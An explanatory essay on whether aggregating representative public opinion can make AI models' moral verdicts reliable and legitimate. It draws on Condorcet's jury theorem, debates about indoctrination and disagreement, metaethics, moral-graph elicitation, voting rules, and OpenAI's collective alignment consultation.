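Models that give balanced answers may still have leanings that appear when they have to decide. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), language models gave balanced answers to contested questions but took definite positions when acting as judges. They often settled moral dilemmas on utilitarian grounds, such as saving more lives, and relied on constitutional precedent in political disputes. Developers already use models as judges, for example to apply a constitution during training, so these leanings can affect other models.

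A chatbot can also take a side without recommending anything. If it lists three options and tells the grandchild to choose, it treats the decision as the grandchild's. The father may think the decision belongs to the family, and others would say it belongs to the grandmother. Leaving the choice to the user is much less controversial when the question affects only them, such as whether to become a vegetarian.

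### Should a fixed floor exclude some views?

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that developers should decide some matters firmly instead of representing everyone's values. They point out that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment, and that 67 countries criminalise same-sex relations. A model that faithfully reflected these opinions would endorse practices that AI companies publicly reject.

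Some of their evidence is weaker, such as a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting jobs through connections was common. People can report a practice without approving of it. A more telling finding is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe was never justifiable.

They propose instead a floor that no population's preferences can override. A model should aim to solve the user's problem competently, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, they welcome variation in language and custom, and they think Overton pluralism suits real trade-offs, such as the one between individualism and collectivism. Pluralists accept limits too, and Sorensen and colleagues allow safety restrictions on the Overton window and on steering. The two sides disagree about what the limits should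 exclude and how to justify them.

The floor would probably let a model present the case for not telling the grandmother. But if she asked the family's assistant whether she had cancer, it could not answer "no". It is less clear whether the assistant could avoid the question. Kazeev and Phan count strategically incomplete answers as dishonest when a model gives them to win approval, but they accept omissions that the law requires.

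The floor also probably does not exclude everything they want it to. They use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that authorities apply rules predictably and uniformly, and a government could apply a law against homosexuality that way. Their test puts a disagreement in the permitted range if no external benchmark makes one side correct and both sides respect the floor. They say that values about gender roles have no such benchmark, so the test permits disagreement about those values whenever both sides respect the floor. To exclude caste segregation, which they also oppose, they seem to need another principle, such as equal treatment. The floor works better against the belief that children need physical punishment, because evidence about the effects of punishment bears on whether the belief is true.

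Pluralists can reply that a developer owes a justification to the people whose views it excludes. Kazeev and Phan consider a version of this objection, that their floor is a set of Western, post-Enlightenment values presented as universal. They concede that the floor comes from a tradition, but argue that each part has a standard other than popular opinion. For example, accuracy depends on the facts, and honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its own estimates of what is true.

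This explains how to check whether a model is honest, but not why honesty should take priority over comfort. Researchers could measure comfort too, for example by assessing how distressed a dying woman is. A family that believes kindness sometimes requires a lie could accept all the measurements and still reject the rule that honesty comes first.

Kazeev and Phan have another argument that applies more directly to such a family. People say they want honest AI, even though they tend to reward flattery, so the floor matches what they want on reflection. But this is a claim about people's preferences, and testing it requires deciding whom to ask and how. Someone who wants honesty in general may make an exception when a person is dying.

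They also propose that developers publish the floor with their reasons for it and let affected communities challenge it. The people it excludes would then get a hearing, but somebody would still have to rule on their challenges. Pluralists can't reasonably demand that everyone accept the result, because a defender of caste segregation could then veto the exclusion of that view. They too need a way to decide which objections are reasonable.

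## Would a perfectly representative sample make moral verdicts more reliable?

Suppose a developer's raters match the target population in every respect that affects their judgments, so the developer knows exactly what share of the population would tell the grandmother about her cancer. The epistemic version of the contingency worry is about whether the model's verdict is likely to be correct, and a perfect sample doesn't settle that because it shows only what the population thinks. Whether the population is right depends partly on what makes a moral verdict right.

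### When a majority is more reliable than its members

The best argument that numbers help is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, from 1785. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem has two conditions:

- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and it is above one half.
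- Independence: whether one voter is right makes no difference to the chance that another is.

If both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd-numbered groups, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with about 94% for five hospice nurses who are each right 80% of the time.

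The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are usually wrong. If each of the 101 is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further.

Representative sampling does not raise competence above one half. If 40% of the population judges the grandmother's case correctly, about 40% of a perfectly representative sample will too. People may be better than chance at moral questions in general and still be usually wrong about a particular kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which lying witnesses seem honest. Deathbed cases could be another example, if healthy people tend to misjudge what dying people want to know.

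### Mistakes that people share

Raters usually work alone, so they don't influence one another's answers. This does not make them independent in Condorcet's sense, because the same things can influence all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, language and concepts, and circumstances such as noise or heat. Raters judging advice about the grandmother read the same response and instructions, and many grew up with the same ideas about death.

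Suppose there is a 70% chance that a culture's ideas about illness are a good guide to the grandmother's case. Each member of the culture is right 75% of the time if they are, and 25% of the time if they are not, which makes each member right 60% of the time overall (0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25%). But a majority of 101 members will almost always be right if the culture's ideas are sound, and almost always wrong if they are misleading. The majority is therefore right about 70% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if members made their errors independently. Polling a million people would not improve on that, so a single nurse who was right 80% of the time would be more reliable than the majority.

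More recent jury theorems allow for such shared influences. In one of them, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones. But even an infinitely large group is right only when the shared evidence and circumstances point towards the truth, and in half of the cases where they point neither way.

Random sampling does provide a kind of independence, which is easy to confuse with Condorcet's. If 60% of a population would tell the grandmother, each person drawn at random has a 60% chance of saying so, whatever the others said. This makes a sample a good guide to the population's opinion, but random sampling doesn't protect against a mistake that most of the population has made. A better sample would only give a more precise estimate of how many people make it.

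Some dependence between people is harmless. Barnett and Li, in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, imagine a series of coins that each have a true statement on one side and a false one on the other, and that tend to land the same way as the coin before. The first lands true 75% of the time, and the majority of five is right 91% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from the later coins being more accurate (the fifth lands true about 86% of the time), but the majority is still more accurate than any single coin. But each coin directly affects only the next one, so its influence fades over the series. The influence of a culture that shaped every rater doesn't fade in this way.

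A representative panel's judgments may well be closer to independent than those of the 40 or so contractors who trained InstructGPT, because people with different backgrounds have fewer influences in common. But this is a reason to want a varied panel, and a representative panel may not be very varied. If 90% of a country belongs to one religion, so will about 90% of a representative panel, and a panel with equal numbers from ten traditions would probably share fewer mistakes. A developer who wanted the most reliable majority might therefore choose a deliberately unrepresentative panel.

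### Better by what standard?

To find out whether its raters are competent, a developer would have to compare their verdicts with the right answers. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this is a problem for the claim that a crowd gives an AI better ethics than one person would. "Better" requires a standard. If the standard is the crowd's own combined view, the claim is only that the crowd agrees with itself, so the standard has to come from some ethical view that the developer already holds. But many people want an AI to follow the crowd precisely so that developers do not impose their own ethical views.

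The comparison of models trained on different selections of PRISM's raters shows how easily this circularity arises, because the models were judged against a constitution that members of the public had helped write. The representative panel's better result is evidence, at most, that its preferences resembled what Americans wanted from a chatbot. Showing that the model trained on that panel gave better moral advice would require a different kind of evidence.

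Baum treats whether consulting many people produces better results by a given standard as an empirical question, and he leaves it open. Averaging could remove individual quirks, but it would do harm if, in the words of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Baum quotes, "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences".

A developer could try to escape the circularity by testing raters on questions with uncontroversial answers, such as whether to poison the grandmother for her money. Raters who failed would be poor judges, but almost everyone would pass, and passing wouldn't show that someone is reliable about whether to tell her the diagnosis. The developer could also check whether raters inconsistently change their verdict when the patient is a grandfather. This could expose bad judges without the developer knowing the right answers, but it couldn't identify good ones, because a person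 can be consistently wrong.

### If disagreement is the problem

The jury theorem concerns how often people are right, whereas the contingency worry starts from the discovery that a verdict would have been different if other people had made it. In *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mogensen (2016) proposes that if learning about the arbitrary origins of a belief gives someone a reason to abandon it, it does so because of the significance of disagreement. On this account, a believer whose twin was raised in another faith should find this troubling because the twin disagrees and nothing suggests that he is the worse judge.

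If Mogensen is right, a representative poll partly addresses the worry, because it replaces a guess about what other raters would have said with a count of what they do say. Suppose 95% of the population would tell the grandmother, and the other 5% are no better informed. A developer then has little disagreement to worry about. But if the split is 60–40, the poll confirms the reason for doubt, since two-fifths of apparently competent people reject the verdict. The developer can't answer their objection by citing the majority.

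The poll also leaves out people who could have existed but don't. Mogensen acknowledges that some beliefs seem arbitrary even though nobody disputes them. According to DiPaolo and Simpson, he thinks a merely possible disagreement can undermine a belief if it is arbitrary that nobody actually disagrees. This view needs some limit, since somebody could have disagreed with almost any belief.

Barnett and Li imagine a tyrant who foresees which 1,000 people will come to believe some claim and executes them all. The 1,000 survivors unanimously reject the claim, but if they know what happened, they should be much less confident in their consensus. Barnett and Li treat other people's opinions as a sample of evidence, and the victims' absence biases that sample because we know what they would have thought. Merely realising that an equally good judge could have disagreed with you adds nothing to the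 sample, because it doesn't tell you how such judges tend to decide.

This distinction works well for rater pools. When OpenAI counted disagreement with its researchers against applicants, it did something like what the tyrant did, though far milder and for a better reason. Anyone who knows about the screening should discount the agreement among the people who remained. The mere possibility that another pool would have disagreed is a much weaker reason to discount it, at least without evidence of what that pool would say.

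It is harder to decide whether a representative sample should include past and future people. Suppose most people a century ago would have kept the diagnosis from the grandmother. Being alive now does not by itself make anyone a better judge than they were. A developer could reply that we now know more about how patients cope with bad news. That is a good reply if the two generations disagree about how patients cope, but not if they disagree only about whether honesty matters more than comfort. Nobody can poll future people, although a steady trend in opinion would be some evidence of what they will think.

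Mogensen's *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014) argues that human morality reflects accidents of our species' history, much as a whale's horizontal tail reflects its descent from four-legged land animals. Charles Darwin had suggested that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A survey of every human who has ever lived would include no one with that bee-like morality, so even unanimity among humans would not remove this contingency.

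Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, objects that these imaginary dissenters can't undermine all our moral beliefs. If evolution had gone only slightly differently, our counterparts would still have agreed with us about some of them. If it had gone very differently, they would have disagreed, but they would not have been our epistemic peers, meaning people with comparable evidence or an equal chance of being right. This is a reasonable defence of beliefs that nearly all humans share. It doesn't help a developer that has consulted only one country, because the people elsewhere who would keep the news from the grandmother are real and may be good judges.

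### If indoctrination is the problem

DiPaolo and Simpson think disagreement is only part of the problem. They imagine Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against women's suffrage. He was once interested in feminist ideas, but his seminary teachers reprimanded him for it, and the agreement of people around him later hardened his opposition. His aunt tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because he was raised to think patriarchy is natural.

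DiPaolo and Simpson think the aunt may be drawing Ernest's attention to how he came to hold his belief, which he may have overlooked. He already knew that intelligent people disagree with him. According to DiPaolo and Simpson, teachers who indoctrinate typically discourage questions, treat acceptance as a matter of loyalty, teach students to distrust outsiders, attach pride to agreement and shame to doubt, or repeat a doctrine far more than learning it requires.

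On this account, a representative sample could make moral verdicts less reliable. Polling Ernest's community would have reassured him, because his neighbours had absorbed similar teaching. Suppose indoctrination has shaped the views of 60% of a population on some question, and only 30% of those people judge it correctly, compared with 70% of everyone else. In a perfectly representative sample, 46% of people would judge correctly (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70%), so the majority would be wrong. In a sample that left out the indoctrinated people, 70% would judge correctly.

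A developer who took this seriously would ask raters what their views are and how they came to hold them. But DiPaolo and Simpson concede that indoctrination comes in degrees and that whether it has happened is often contestable. People who have been indoctrinated may also find it hard to detect. A developer who excluded raters from strict religious families might be removing indoctrinated people, or just people whose views it disliked.

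Indoctrination may be more reliable about ordinary morality than about religion and ideology. DiPaolo and Simpson's claim that it mostly instils falsehoods is convincing for whole religions and ideologies, because they contradict one another. A Christian, for example, will think that most indoctrination produces some other faith or atheism. But strict communities also teach children not to steal or be cruel, and outsiders agree with them about that. Evidence that a rater's family forbade questions is therefore a better reason to distrust the rater's view of women's suffrage than their view of theft.

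### What would make the verdict correct?

The argument so far has assumed that there is a correct answer and that the population might get it wrong. Philosophers disagree about this. The value of a perfectly representative sample depends heavily on which view is right in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

| View | What would make it right to tell the grandmother | What a perfect sample provides |
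|---|---|---|
| Realism | Moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion | Evidence, if the people in it are good judges |
| Cultural relativism | The norms of the relevant culture | Nearly the whole answer, once someone has chosen the culture |
| Constructivism, in one common form | What people would endorse on reflection | A record of what they think before reflecting |
| No moral facts | Nothing | A record of what people want |

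For a realist, whether a representative sample makes moral verdicts more reliable depends on how competent and independent the people in it are. A realist could reasonably favor consulting the public because ordinary people know a lot about families and illness, or oppose it because a whole society can be wrong, as most people now think societies were when they denied women the vote.

For a relativist who takes a culture's norms to be whatever most of its members accept, the conditions of the jury theorem hold almost automatically. A randomly chosen member is more likely than not to share the majority's view, which this theory counts as correct, and random draws are independent, as the theorem requires. If 60% of the culture would tell the grandmother, a random panel of 101 members will reach the correct verdict by majority vote about 98% of the time. Baum's circle is harmless here because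 the crowd's view is the standard of correctness.

But under relativism, the choice of population partly determines what the moral truth is. If the grandmother emigrated forty years ago, she may belong to the culture of her village, her church or the country where she is dying. These cultures may have different norms, and no sampling method can identify the right one to sample. Relativism also implies that Ernest's aunt was wrong about women's suffrage for as long as most people in her culture opposed it, which many philosophers regard as a serious objection to the view.

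A constructivist holds that moral truths result from some process of reasoning or agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems can apply to such truths, provided the process happened in society before the vote. If the panel's own vote determined what was correct, the panel could not be wrong, and there would be no independent truth for it to track.

But if the truth is what people would endorse after reflection they have yet to do, present opinion may be a poor guide. Suppose 60% of people would now tell the grandmother. After talking to families who had faced the same decision, a quarter of that 60% would change their minds, and so would a tenth of the other 40%. Support would fall to 45% + 4% = 49%. A perfect sample of today's opinions would then give the wrong verdict, even though most people in it would reach the right one after those conversations.

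Coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known proposal for an AI to follow reflective judgments. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and act on that. Baum replies that designers would still have to decide in advance whose wishes to extrapolate, how to identify them and how to combine them. Designers would also need to define good reflection, since a week with a hospice nurse and a week with a priest could each improve someone's judgment and still lead to different advice.

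If there are no moral facts, reliability is the wrong standard for moral verdicts, and only the political worry about arbitrariness remains.

### Asking which values are wiser

Researchers can ask people directly about moral improvement instead of simulating it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject voting and averaging because these methods favour the middle of current opinion over what they call its "forward edge". They propose a moral graph, which records the values people hold and which of those values they consider wiser than others.

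The participants were 500 Americans, matched to the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult questions, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in that situation. If someone offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what had mattered to them. It turned each interview into a "values card", a short list of things the person pays attention to and regards as part of living well.

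Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it against other concerns. If a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added an arrow to the graph from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

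For the grandmother, one card might be about protecting her from distress and another about giving her the truth. A third, about finding out how much she wants to know, could take account of both. If most people thought that someone who moved to the third card had become wiser, asking her would rank higher in the graph, even if few people had started with that value.

The researchers chose the winning values with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other high-scoring values. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals. In one result, participants judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. This counts against the simplest form of Overton pluralism.

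The main evidence that this process finds better values comes from the abortion question. In 60 interviews, women said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgments, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method moves expertise up the ranking without anyone having to pick the experts. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question. These women expressed 20 different values, and 78% of their interviews produced a value other than "Informed Autonomy". Counting its rise as an improvement also assumes that women with this experience judge the question better than other people do. That is plausible, but it is the kind of outside standard that Baum says we need.

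The method also assumes that people can recognise wisdom in a story written to make the change look wise. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the results and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One could easily write the opposite story about the grandmother, in which someone who always believed in asking learns that the question itself can frighten a dying woman. A good test would show different people equally persuasive stories in each direction.

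PageRank also relies on chains of comparisons. If B is wiser than A, and C is wiser than B, it counts this as support for C over A. Majority judgments don't always follow such chains, as the circular majorities among the three replies showed. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, whose arrows they ignored, but they had limited data for finding others. Their 500 participants read three stories each, which gave at most 1,500 judgments, or an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 arrows.

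The method therefore still uses a representative sample and a majority rule, although people now vote on whether a change is an improvement instead of on what to do. This is probably closer to what a constructivist wants than an ordinary poll, because it asks people to consider reasons for moving beyond their present values. But the process typically took participants 15 minutes, and they were all Americans. If a shared upbringing has given them the same mistaken idea of wisdom, the graph will contain that mistake.

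## Is the choice that remains still arbitrary?

The political version of the contingency worry is that nobody gave the raters, or the company that hired them, authority to settle moral questions for everyone else. A company that consults a representative public to answer this worry still has to design the consultation. Its design choices would be easier to accept if it had good reasons for them and the people affected could get those choices changed. OpenAI now publishes many of its reasons but still makes the final decisions itself.

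### What designers settle before anyone votes

Besides the claim that crowds are wise, Baum considers two reasons for making an AI follow society's combined views. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Yudkowsky, for instance, wrote that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The other is that designers who would rather not think about ethics can leave it to everyone else. Baum objects that designers must make three sets of ethical decisions before the public can decide anything:

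- Standing: whose views count.
- Measurement: how to find out what those people's views are.
- Aggregation: how to combine the views.

Standing includes the choice of target population, and even a plan to include everybody leaves hard cases. A designer would have to decide whether to include children, and about a quarter of all people are under 15. A designer might also want to exclude violent psychopaths, but would need a definition of them, and ideas about mental illness have changed greatly over time.

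People's views are hard to measure because the result depends on the method. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car trained on her driving would speed, while one that followed her stated preferences would save energy. One could argue that either car follows her values. Similarly, people might say in a survey that a dying patient should know the truth, then hide the diagnosis from their own mother. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future doesn't matter at all. Much of the variation seemed to come from the measurement methods.

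Aggregation can go wrong when some people take part more than others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Weighting preferences by strength creates another problem, because some people hold values they refuse to trade off. If one relative thinks it is absolutely forbidden to deceive the dying and another thinks the same about frightening them, both preferences are infinitely strong. A designer could cap the strength of any preference, but this would misrepresent both relatives.

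Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid ethics by consulting the public. Consultation can still reduce how far designers impose their own views, which is a weaker but important argument for giving people a say. A company that decides how to count opinions about the grandmother has less control than one that decides what to tell her family, provided that several reasonable ways of counting would give the same answer.

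### Voting on the voting rule

Letting people vote on the rule may not remove the developer's remaining control, because the same votes can produce different winners depending on the counting method. When 100 raters ranked three replies about the grandmother, telling her won under the plurality rule, saying nothing won under the Copeland rule, and asking how much she wants to know won under the Borda rule.

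Suppose the same people now vote on which of these rules to use, and each ranks the rules by how much they like the resulting replies. Someone who ranks telling first and asking second will rank plurality first and Borda second. The rankings of the rules therefore match the rankings of the replies. If the developer counts this new vote by plurality, plurality wins, and the same is true of the Copeland and Borda rules. In a further vote on how to count this one, the rule used for counting would win again.

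The regress is less serious when people broadly agree. With three options, if more than two-thirds of voters rank the same one first, all three rules choose it. People would also be more likely to agree on a rule if they were choosing it for thousands of future prompts. They could not easily predict which rule would favour their own side, so they would have more reason to consider which was fair.

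The developer would still have to decide who could vote, which is the boundary problem again. Baum points out that in the United States and other countries, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. This shows that a process cannot determine its own starting point, but also that people can use a badly designed process to improve it. Few would say that women's votes are illegitimate because only men approved them.

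### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Suppose a developer decides to represent US adults and to count each of them equally. A critic who calls this arbitrary might mean any of three things:

- It is contingent: the developer could have chosen differently.
- It is unreasoned: the developer had no good reason for it.
- It is unaccountable: the people affected cannot make the developer answer for it or get it changed.

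Almost every choice is contingent, and this alone is rarely a good objection. Another reasonable voting system might have given a country a different government. People who voted for the losing side can still have good reasons to accept the result, partly because they can vote the government out later and campaign to change the system.

| How the developer chose its raters | Contingent? | Unreasoned? | Unaccountable? |
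|---|---|---|---|
| It hired whoever was available and told nobody | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| It published its sampling frame and good reasons for it | Yes | No | Partly |
| It did the same, and an outside body can order changes | Yes | No | Much less |

A developer in the second row might say that its choice is arbitrary only in the sense that it could have chosen differently. This is a good answer to the complaint that it had no reasons, but publication makes the developer only partly accountable. Critics can point out that the sampling frame omits people who are seriously ill, but the developer can ignore them.

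Good reasons may also support several options equally well. A developer could justify representing US adults because the census is good, or representing its users because they read the answers. In such cases it is often fine just to pick one, as a country does when it decides which side of the road to drive on, since either side suits nearly everyone. But a panel of Americans suits some people better than others, so the people it suits less can reasonably want a say as well as an explanation.

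### Is a fair procedure enough?

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) connect Iason Gabriel's 2020 work on fair processes with the political philosophy of John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. (Seth Baum, who made the argument about standing, measurement and aggregation, is a different author.) They place a 2025 article by Gabriel and Keeling, whose subtitle describes AI alignment as "the fair treatment of claims", in the same tradition. Gabriel and Keeling look to fair, participatory deliberation for the principles an AI should follow.

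This approach explains why a contingent choice need not be arbitrary. The grandmother has a claim to know about her own illness, and her family may have a claim to care for her in its own way. Two fair processes could weigh these claims differently and reach different principles. In either process, the person who lost would have had their claim heard, much like someone who loses an arbitration they agreed to.

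Under this approach, a developer's reasons must also meet a higher standard. "These raters were cheap to recruit" may be a sensible reason for the company, but it doesn't justify the choice to a patient whom the company left out. A better reason would be one the patient could accept as fair, such as that the panel included other people with terminal illnesses.

But people disagree about what is fair too. Counting every person equally and counting every country equally are both defensible, and they can give opposite verdicts. Some people may also have claims they never state. Gabriel's 2020 article discusses poor people who have adapted to poverty by wanting less. Similarly, a grandmother who has spent her life deferring to her family might never ask for the truth, and a process that responded only to stated claims would miss hers.

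### Counting verdicts or weighing reasons

Baum and Slavkovik argue that such procedures cannot replace moral reasoning. They distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's judgments, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as honesty and comfort. A developer who confuses the two may think that counting votes removes the need to weigh honesty against comfort, but each rater still weighs them privately before voting.

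Suppose three raters agree that the family should tell the grandmother only if she would want to know and if her wishes should outweigh her family's.

| Rater | Would she want to know? | Should her wishes outweigh her family's? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Tell her |
| Ben | Yes | No | Say nothing |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Say nothing |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Say nothing |

If the developer counts verdicts, the raters favor silence by two to one. If it counts answers to the two underlying questions, a majority says yes to each, which implies that the family should tell her. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Each rater's answers are consistent, but they do not settle which count the developer should use.

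Counting reasons would also leave the model to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik illustrate this with a moderation system deciding whether to remove the well-known photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. In their example, protecting children favours removing it, while public access and historical importance favour leaving it up. A rule that permits any option with at least two considerations in its favour would allow only leaving the photograph up, whereas a rule that rejects any option with a consideration against it would allow neither. Stakeholders could vote on which rule to use, but the designers would then need to justify deciding by vote.

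They don't reject social aggregation. They think that when people disagree about moral principles, the best available process states its assumptions and remains open to scrutiny and revision. This standard is sensible, but a developer can nominally meet much of it while keeping all the power to decide what to revise.

### Choosing the design to get the answer

A developer's published reasons for choosing a design may not be its real ones. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that a developer could work out which of the ethically defensible designs would produce the result it wants, and choose that one. With the 100 raters, a developer who wanted the model to recommend silence could adopt the Copeland rule and truthfully explain that the winner beats every rival head to head. A developer who wanted the opposite advice could adopt plurality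 and cite its simplicity. Baum compares such biased consultations to the sham elections that authoritarian governments use to look legitimate.

As a safeguard, the developer could publicly commit to a population and an aggregation rule before collecting any ratings, as scientists sometimes register their analyses in advance. This would help less if the developer could already predict the result from earlier surveys.

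Raters can also manipulate the result. Under the Borda rule, asking the grandmother (C) wins with 112 points, ahead of saying nothing (B) with 102 and telling her (A) with 86. Thirty-four raters prefer B, then C, then A. If 11 of them falsely rank C last, C loses 11 points and A gains 11. Their favourite, B, then wins with 102 points, against 101 for C and 97 for A. Baum cites proofs that, under common conditions, no voting system can remove the incentive for such tactical voting. Paid raters who don't know the rule can hardly exploit it, but publishing the rule for accountability would make manipulation easier.

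People can also change the values that a survey later finds. Baum's examples range from moral education and open debate, which he considers good, to propaganda, forced assimilation and genocide. Barnett and Li's hypothetical tyrant, who killed everyone who would have disagreed with the survivors, therefore resembles real events. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if colonists had not killed so many of them. According to Baum, they tend to place more value on future generations and on nature. Even a perfectly representative sample of people now living in the Americas gives these views less weight than it would have without those killings.

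A designer needs a standard to distinguish good influences from bad ones. Baum argues that the standard cannot come from society's combined values, because it helps determine what those values are. He suggests that an AI could mainly follow some other ethical theory, such as maximising well-being, and follow public opinion where doing so would reduce well-being only slightly. That would limit the damage from manipulation, but the designers would be openly imposing an ethical theory, which many of them hoped to avoid by consulting the public.

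### Ways to make the choice more accountable

A developer could report what its model would advise under several designs. Three populations, two ways of weighting people and three rules make 18 combinations. If 17 of them lead the model to advise telling the grandmother, a critic who would have preferred another design has little to complain about. If only ten do, the developer knows that its choice of design determined the advice, and it might have the model explain both sides. But it shouldn't treat ten to eight as a vote, because it could change the count just by adding another rule that usually gives the same result as plurality.

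The developer could also choose a rule by stating the conditions it should satisfy. Arrow's theorem shows that some attractive conditions conflict, so the developer would have to explain which it gave up. Even simple conditions can be doubtful in moral cases. Baum and Slavkovik question anonymity, which requires a rule to ignore who holds each opinion, because experience and personal stakes sometimes matter. For example, the grandmother's opinion about her own diagnosis surely deserves more weight than a stranger's.

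They also discuss a condition, proposed by the economist Amartya Sen in 1970, that leaves certain decisions to particular individuals. It seems to suit the grandmother well, but Sen proved that it can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Suppose a hospital leaflet describes how her illness will end, and at most one person will read it. The grandmother's first choice is that nobody reads it, her second is that she does, and her last is that her son does. Her son's first choice is that she reads it, his second is that he does, and his last is that nobody does.

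If each of them may decide whether to read it, he will read it and she won't, because she prefers that nobody does and he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Yet both of them would prefer that she read it instead of him. A designer who wants to protect personal decisions must therefore sometimes override a preference that everyone shares.

Public consultation could help choose among such conditions, especially if people considered them before knowing which verdicts would follow. But somebody would still have to choose the first participants and describe the options. The consultation would also give people little control unless the developer promised to follow the result.

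An appeal process could correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. Baum and Slavkovik want people to be able to trace an AI's decisions to explicit justifications and challenge them, and the "AI courts" proposed in *Public Constitutional AI* could hear those challenges. But the grandmother can't appeal against advice she never learns about. A patients' organisation would need the right to bring a case for people like her, and the developer should not be able to appoint and dismiss the judges at will.

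### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. After running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to compare the Model Spec with public opinion.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own languages. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. OpenAI's model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and the researchers compared the two sets of rankings.

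The model's rankings using the Spec agreed with people's about 80% of the time, but guessing would produce 50% if the figure counts pairs of responses. The model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. Comparing its rankings with and without the Spec would have helped show how much of the agreement came from the Spec. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

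OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a model looked for patterns, suggested changes and tested whether they increased agreement. In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they supported the final proposals.

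After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals and declined or postponed others. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician or party, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to narrower audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

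OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Participants ranked the replies to one prompt at a time and may not have considered wider social effects. A single persuasive letter can look harmless even if a million personalised letters would distort an election. But OpenAI could have explained this risk to the participants and asked them again. It would then have known whether the refusal had public support or overruled an informed majority.

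The company also said it was less likely to adopt public proposals about rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Users can change many of a model's defaults, such as its tone, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override. OpenAI can reply that these rules mostly concern catastrophic harm, physical danger and illegal conduct, and that a survey of 1,000 people should not decide such matters. This is persuasive for rules about bomb-making instructions, but less so for disputed limits on political speech.

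### Who makes the final decision?

Outsiders can now examine more of the evidence. OpenAI released the participants' responses, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging responses to them. Ordinary comparisons record which response people preferred, but these criteria can help show why. A critic could use them to check whether a crowd rejected some advice because it was dishonest or because it was unkind.

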